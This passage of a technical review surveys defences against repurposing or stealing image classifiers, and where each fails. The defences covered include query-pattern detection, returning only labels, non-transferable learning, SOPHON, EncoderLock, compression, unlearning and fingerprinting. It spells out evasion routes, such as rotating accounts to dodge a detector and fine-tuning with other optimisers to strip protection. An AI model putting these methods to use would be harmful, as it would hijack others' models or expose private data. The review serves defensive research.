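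Returning only labels limits what an attacker can learn, but only weakly. With six emotion labels and 85 equally likely people, no method could identify the right person from a single answer more than 7.1 per cent of the time (6 in 85). But an attacker who can send three differently altered versions of the same picture could receive one of up to 216 combinations of labels, which in principle is enough to tell all 85 people apart.

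## Can repurposing be detected or prevented?

The operator of a hosted model sees every query and decides what to return. A developer who publishes the weights can do neither, and can only try to train a model that is hard to reuse. Once someone has stolen a model and adapted it, the owner can at best prove where it came from.

### Watching for near-identical queries

Someone estimating gradients from queries has to send each picture many times with tiny random changes, which ordinary customers rarely do. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a service that stores earlier queries can recognise this pattern, using a detector taken from work on adversarial examples.

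A small network $G$ turns each incoming picture into 256 numbers. Its training, on pairs of ImageNet photographs, places pictures of the same class close together and pictures of different classes further apart. The detector stores the numbers for each account and compares every new query $x$ with the $k$ most similar stored ones, $x_1, \dots, x_k$:

$$\bar d(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\lVert G(x) - G(x_j)\rVert_2$$

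If this average distance falls below a threshold, the service flags the query and blocks the account. With $k = 50$, the earliest query it can flag is the 51st.

The researchers tried to repurpose two ImageNet classifiers for two medical tasks, grading diabetic retinopathy and sorting skin lesions. They emptied the detector's memory after every flag, as if the attacker had opened a new account. In some runs the attacker started with a program already learned with gradients on a different network. The last column compares the number of flags with the maximum possible, one for every 51 queries.

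| Task | Network attacked | Head start | Accuracy (%) | Queries | Flags | Share of possible flags (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinopathy | AlexNet | No | 79.3 | 134,400 | 2,266 | 86.0 |
| Retinopathy | ResNet-50 | No | 78.2 | 134,400 | 2,237 | 84.9 |
| Skin lesions | AlexNet | No | 79.7 | 51,480 | 980 | 97.1 |
| Skin lesions | ResNet-50 | No | 79.1 | 51,480 | 973 | 96.4 |
| Retinopathy | AlexNet | Yes | 80.0 | 14,400 | 208 | 73.7 |
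| Retinopathy | ResNet-50 | Yes | 77.6 | 14,400 | 193 | 68.4 |
| Skin lesions | AlexNet | Yes | 78.7 | 4,680 | 78 | 85.0 |
| Skin lesions | ResNet-50 | Yes | 75.9 | 4,680 | 73 | 79.6 |

Without a head start, the attacker loses an account every 53 to 60 queries. The attack may take more queries and accounts than the table shows, because the query counts match a single pass over the test pictures, while the paper describes ten passes over the training pictures. For retinopathy, ten passes would take 1.68 million queries and about 28,000 accounts.

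A head start cuts lost accounts by about 90 per cent. But it also removes much of the reason for the attack, because the attacker's own network already performs the task with 79 to 81 per cent accuracy. The attacker would still need the service only to get free computing or to make another party look responsible.

Zheng and colleagues gave the detector unlimited memory and did not test it against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker could avoid being flagged by switching accounts after every 50 queries. The attack in the table that needs the fewest queries would then take 94 accounts, so the protection depends on how hard it is to open an account. If the detector's memory were limited, the attacker could also send unrelated pictures between attack queries to push earlier queries out of memory.

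The effect on ordinary customers is also uncertain. The researchers set the threshold so that 0.1 per cent of ImageNet photographs, sent in random order, would raise a flag. If a single flag blocks an account, a customer who sends 1,000 pictures a day would be blocked about once a day. Real customers may also send frames from one video or many views of one product, which resemble each other far more than random photographs do and so might raise more flags. The medical pictures also resemble each other, because they all show skin or the back of an eye. The researchers did not test unaltered medical pictures, so some of the flags may be due to the subject and not the attack.

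The detector is designed to catch a program while an attacker is still training it. A finished program needs only one query per picture, although the large, identical frame it puts around every picture might still make the queries look alike. Other attacks don't send near-copies. AReS, from Zhang and colleagues, sends each training picture once, and SnatchML sends unaltered pictures. Both attacks are newer than the detector, so its original tests could not include them.

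Zheng and colleagues know of only one earlier defence, hierarchical random switching, which randomises parts of the model while it runs so that an attacker cannot rely on fixed weights. Its developers tested it only against attackers with full access to the model.

### Returning only the top label

A service can also return only the top-scoring label, which hides the small differences between scores that gradient estimates and SnatchML rely on. In the EuroSAT test, returning only the label removed all of the benefit AReS got from the service, while shortening the list of scores had little effect.

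Ghorbel and colleagues assume that an outside attacker sees the model's scores, and they did not test SnatchML with labels alone. With only labels, the basic form of SnatchML should do badly at telling apart people who show the same emotion.

Labels are still enough for some attacks. A square-counting program learned on a downloaded copy and the training-time attack of Salem and colleagues both need only the top label. An attacker can even learn a program from labels if there are few to choose from. In the rotated-digit experiment of Ye and colleagues, for example, trying four rotations on 50 pictures took 200 queries. The search is far harder with 150,000 pixel values to adjust. An attacker would have to make changes large enough to alter some labels and count how many pictures get the right label.

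Hiding a model's scores also hurts honest customers. A clinic, for example, may need the scores to find every scan on which the model is unsure, so that a doctor can check it. Some services can't hide their numerical outputs because those are what they sell. Clarifai and OpenAI, for example, sell access to encoders that return a list of features for customers to build on (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2024, *Probe-Me-Not*).

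### Training a model to fail elsewhere

A developer who publishes weights can watch no queries and hide no scores. Non-transferable learning, introduced in 2022, tries to build the restriction into the weights. Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025), in *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, give its general objective as

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{D_s}\big[L(f_\theta(x), y)\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D_t}\big[L(f_\theta(x), y)\big]$$

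where $D_s$ holds the pictures the model should handle, $D_t$ those it should not, and $\lambda$ sets how much the restriction counts. Training lowers the error on the first set and raises it on the second.

The error on forbidden pictures has no upper limit, so the model could keep lowering the total loss by becoming more confidently wrong about them, while getting worse at its proper task. The original method therefore caps this error. It also pushes the hidden features of permitted and forbidden pictures apart. If the developer has no forbidden pictures, a generator can produce variations on the permitted ones, and the model learns to fail on everything that differs from its own data.

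This protects only against someone who uses the model as delivered. Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) show in *SOPHON* how easily further training removes the protection. They started with a CAFormer, a 54-million-parameter image classifier, trained on ten easy ImageNet classes. CIFAR-10 was the forbidden task, and the attacker trained for 20 passes.

| Starting point | Original task (%) | CIFAR-10, only a new last layer trained (%) | CIFAR-10, all weights trained (%) |
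|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | – | – | 62.7 |
| Ordinary model | 99.6 | 44.5 | 84.8 |
| Non-transferable learning | 90.2 | 56.2 | 84.4 |
| SOPHON | 96.2 | 10.4 | 15.2 |

Non-transferable learning reduced the model's performance on the original task by more than nine points but barely reduced the attacker's performance. When only a new last layer was trained (a linear probe), the protected model was even easier to reuse than the ordinary one.

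### Simulating the attacker during training

SOPHON, the method in the last row, prepares the model for an attacker who fine-tunes it. Its objective is

$$\min_\theta\ -\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_A,\ \phi\sim\Phi}\,L\big(\phi(f_\theta(x))\big) + \mu\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_S}\,L\big(f_\theta(x)\big)$$

Here $D_A$ contains the forbidden images and $D_S$ the original ones, $\phi$ is a fine-tuning method drawn from a set $\Phi$, and $\mu$ balances the two goals. Unlike in non-transferable learning, the first term measures the error after fine-tuning.

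No formula gives that error, so the method simulates the attack. It copies the model, fine-tunes the copy on forbidden pictures for 50 steps with a randomly chosen learning rate and batch size, and adds up the copy's errors over those steps. It then changes the original model's weights so that the same fine-tuning would produce a larger total error. An ordinary training step on the original task repairs some of the damage, and the cycle runs 800 times.

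Maximising the usual loss made training unstable. If $p$ is the probability of the right class, the gradient for that class's score has size $1-p$, so it grows as the model gets worse. Deng and colleagues instead minimise $-\log(1-p)$, whose gradient has size $p$. At a probability of 1 per cent, the first gradient is 0.99 and the second is 0.01, so training stabilises once the model fails. An alternative loss rewards equal probabilities for all classes. It needs no labels, but it suppresses every task on the forbidden pictures, so it would be useless for an emotion model that must still work on faces.

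The tests covered five forbidden classification tasks, three with everyday objects and two with digits. After 20 passes of fine-tuning, accuracy was between 8.8 and 19.6 per cent, about the same as guessing. Five architectures gave similar results on CIFAR-10, where the highest accuracy was 18 per cent. The method also worked on an image generator trained on small photographs, with faces as the forbidden subject. After 20 passes, the generator's error in predicting noise on faces was 0.705, compared with 0.479 for a model trained from scratch.

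These tests used the Momentum optimiser. Adadelta reached 56.4 per cent on CIFAR-10 in the same 20 passes, and 78.8 per cent after 30 more. Adam reached 75.6 per cent. Both results are at least ten points better than training from scratch. Deng and colleagues note that the attacker needs about ten times as many passes as training from scratch would take. Even so, 50 passes over a set of tiny pictures take little compute. The simulation also uses Adam, so the attack that undid the protection was not unusual, but it ran for about 12,500 steps, whereas the simulated attackers stop after 50.

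### Would a hardened model resist the other routes?

Deng and colleagues tested neither input programs nor activation prompts. They tried low-rank adapters only in a preliminary experiment, in which the protection held.

Their result for a new last layer is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about linear probes. On the ordinary model, the same layer reached only 44.5 per cent and was still improving when training stopped, so the attacker's probe was not fully trained. The longer runs with Adam and Adadelta appear to cover only fine-tuning of the whole network.

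It is unclear whether SOPHON's hardening also stops input programs. A program can't change the weights, so it can't undo the hardening as fine-tuning does, and if the hidden layers no longer distinguish the forbidden pictures, they give a program little information to use. But SOPHON's simulated attackers all use unaltered pictures. A large learned frame changes what every layer receives, so the network may behave quite differently. Low accuracy on a task doesn't by itself prevent reprogramming, because programs can make even untrained networks read handwritten digits. Adversarial training, a defence designed for altered inputs, did not stop reprogramming either. Deng and colleagues have published their code, so anyone could settle the question for CIFAR-10 by learning a program for the hardened model and another for the ordinary one.

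Ding and colleagues designed EncoderLock to defend against probing, in which an attacker sends pictures to a frozen encoder, receives the features and trains any kind of classifier on them. EncoderLock changes only the weights that matter for the forbidden pictures but not for the permitted ones. It then trains new classifiers to attack the altered encoder, adjusts the encoder to defeat them, and repeats. If the developer has a description of the forbidden subject but no pictures of it, a language model and an image generator produce the training pictures.

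Ding and colleagues report that this works better than non-transferable learning on three architectures. In one test, the method blocked military uses of a vision transformer from Facebook and kept its civilian ones. They study probes and leave out input programs because prompts usually perform worse, and they assume the attacker cannot fine-tune the encoder. They give no guarantee for tasks that are neither permitted nor forbidden. This matters for legitimate users because people adopt a general-purpose encoder largely for tasks its developer never thought of.

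Attackers may be able to undo such protection without forbidden pictures. Hong and colleagues describe an attack, TransNTL, that restores the blocked ability by fine-tuning on less than 10 per cent of the original, permitted data. Their survey lists 11 methods and studies, none of which originally included tests against both this kind of attack and attacks that use forbidden pictures. They ran 15 attacks on five methods, including SOPHON, and found the robustness of existing methods unsatisfactory.

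Newer work has mostly shifted to generative models. *Patronus* (2025), a defence for text-to-image models, argues that earlier defences against fine-tuning focus on simple classification and don't transfer easily to generative models. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that all the earlier defences it compared failed under standard fine-tuning once the attacker varied the learning rate. Its own method, SpecDef, was tested on language models and Stable Diffusion. At sufficient strength, it made training break down at every learning rate tested, with almost no loss of ordinary performance. Those experiments concern attackers who change the weights. A defence that disrupts training but leaves ordinary behaviour intact would probably do little against someone who keeps the weights frozen.

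### Leaving less for a hijacker to read

Ghorbel and colleagues propose two countermeasures to SnatchML. One is to shrink the network to reduce its spare capacity. They tried 14 widths, from a tenth to three quarters of the original, and picked the best compromise between size and accuracy on the original task.

Compression lowers performance on the original task by at most 2.6 points, but it protects against some attacks better than others. A ResNet-9 cut to a tenth of its width detected pneumonia about as well as before (85.1 instead of 85.3 per cent). An attacker using its scores could tell viral from bacterial infections only 54.1 per cent of the time, down from 76.4, but an attacker using hidden activations could do so 75.6 per cent of the time, down from 78.7. When the attacker tried to identify people in the emotion model's training data, shrinking the same network lowered the success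 rate by four points with scores and not at all with activations. Compression therefore helps more against an outsider who sees only scores than against an owner who misuses the model and can also read its activations. Ghorbel and colleagues did not report how a trained classifier, the more powerful attack, performs on the smaller networks.

Their other proposal, meta-unlearning, requires the developer to know the unwanted task in advance. Each round trains the model for one step on the original task, then adjusts the weights to raise the error on the unwanted one. The table gives accuracy without and with this training, for the original task and for two attacks, a trained classifier and SnatchML.

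| Original task, unwanted task | Network | Original task (%) | Trained classifier (%) | SnatchML (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, identity | Small network | 94 → 67 | 84 → 12 | 29 → 33 |
| Emotion, identity | ResNet-9 | 95 → 62 | 41 → 11 | 21 → 27 |
| Emotion, identity | MobileNet | 93 → 77 | 65 → 50 | 24 → 23 |
| Gender, ethnic group | Small network | 87 → 65 | 51 → 15 | 29 → 27 |
| Gender, ethnic group | ResNet-9 | 88 → 76 | 44 → 16 | 28 → 32 |
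| Gender, ethnic group | MobileNet | 85 → 67 | 46 → 45 | 29 → 30 |
| Pneumonia, type of infection | Small network | 80.3 → 62.5 | 70.0 → 37.9 | 54.3 → 62.0 |
| Pneumonia, type of infection | ResNet-9 | 83.0 → 84.3 | 64.8 → 65.1 | 60.2 → 63.1 |
| Pneumonia, type of infection | MobileNet | 79.3 → 75.3 | 66.6 → 58.7 | 65.6 → 59.5 |

The drop from 84 to 12 per cent overstates the protection, because an attacker who switches to SnatchML can still identify 33 per cent of people. SnatchML only compares scores, yet it finds more than the trained classifier does, so the scores still contain information that the classifier misses. The 37.9 per cent for type of infection is also misleading, because there are only two possible answers and an attacker who reverses every one is right 62.1 per cent of the time.

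An emotion model that loses 16 to 33 points is unlikely to sell. Ghorbel and colleagues suggest that unlearning also removes features the original task needs. If both tasks use the same facial features, no training method will completely separate the tasks.

### Proving where a model came from

UniReFP, from Geng and colleagues, gives a model's owner a set of test images, called fingerprints, that should reveal a descendant of the model even if a thief has adapted it to draw boxes or outlines instead of naming objects. The method does not prevent the theft itself.

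The owner takes 100 training pictures in ten groups of ten and adds a small learned pattern to each picture. If the protected model is not a classifier, the owner first fits its backbone with a classification head. The patterns for a group then minimise

$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + L_{\text{features}} - L_{\text{spread}} + \lambda L_{\text{size}}$$

The first term is small when the model reports the same randomly chosen classes for all ten pictures, whatever they show. The second is small when the model's hidden features for the pictures are similar, which matters because a thief usually keeps the backbone. $L_{\text{spread}}$ measures how much the answers of independently trained models vary within the group. It is subtracted, so more variation lowers the total loss. The last term keeps the patterns faint.

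The owner can check a suspect model just by sending it the fingerprints. The owner reduces each response, whether a label, a set of boxes or an outline, to a list of the classes present and compares the lists within each group. Similarity ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. If the model finds both a cat and a dog in each of two pictures and only a car in the third, the three pairs score 1, 0 and 0, an average of one third. The owner averages the scores over all groups and treats the model as stolen if the result is at least 0.5.

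Geng and colleagues tested classification, detection and segmentation on three datasets, with 50 stolen and 50 independent models for each change of task. The AUC for telling the two groups apart was above 0.8 in all 18 cases and at least 0.97 in 13. When the thief also pruned the model or added noise before further fine-tuning, the AUC fell in several cases, to as low as 0.735.

The method often fails against distillation, in which the thief trains a new model to imitate the stolen one. For distilled classifiers, the AUC was between 0.45 and 0.56, close to guessing. LiteGuard, an older method, did better, at 0.60 to 0.79, but it cannot handle a change of task. The AUC also does not measure how often the threshold of 0.5 would lead to a false accusation, and 50 independent models are too few to measure a rate well below 2 per cent.

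In these tests the form of the output changed but the categories did not, as when a pet classifier became a pet detector. A stolen model that now grades tumours would not report pets, so there would be no pet labels to compare. Geng and colleagues also did not test a frozen model hidden behind an input program, which would alter the fingerprints before they reached the network. Fingerprints also don't help when an outsider repurposes the owner's hosted service, because ownership is not in dispute.

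Their advantage is that they leave the model unchanged, so legitimate users lose nothing.

### Defences and routes

In the table, "untested" means that none of these papers reports a test of the combination. "Does not apply" means that an outsider who can only send queries cannot use that route.

| Defence | Input program | Change to activations | Probe or comparison of outputs | Fine-tuning or new head |
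|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Failed | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Stateful detection | Flagged most learning from queries; finished programs untested | Does not apply | Untested | Does not apply |
| Top label only | Failed against programs that read only labels | Does not apply | Removed the benefit of the service for AReS; SnatchML untested | Does not apply |
| Non-transferable learning | Untested | Untested | Failed | Failed |
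| SOPHON | Untested | Untested | Held in one short test | Held in short tests, failed in longer ones |
| EncoderLock | Untested | Untested | Held against trained classifiers | Untested |
| SpecDef | Untested | Untested | Untested | Held on language models and Stable Diffusion |
| Smaller network | Untested | Untested | Mixed against SnatchML; trained classifiers untested | Untested |
| Meta-unlearning | Untested | Untested | Mixed, usually with a large loss on the original task | Untested |
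| UniReFP (evidence only) | Untested | Untested | Untested | Mostly identified the source; failed for distilled classifiers |
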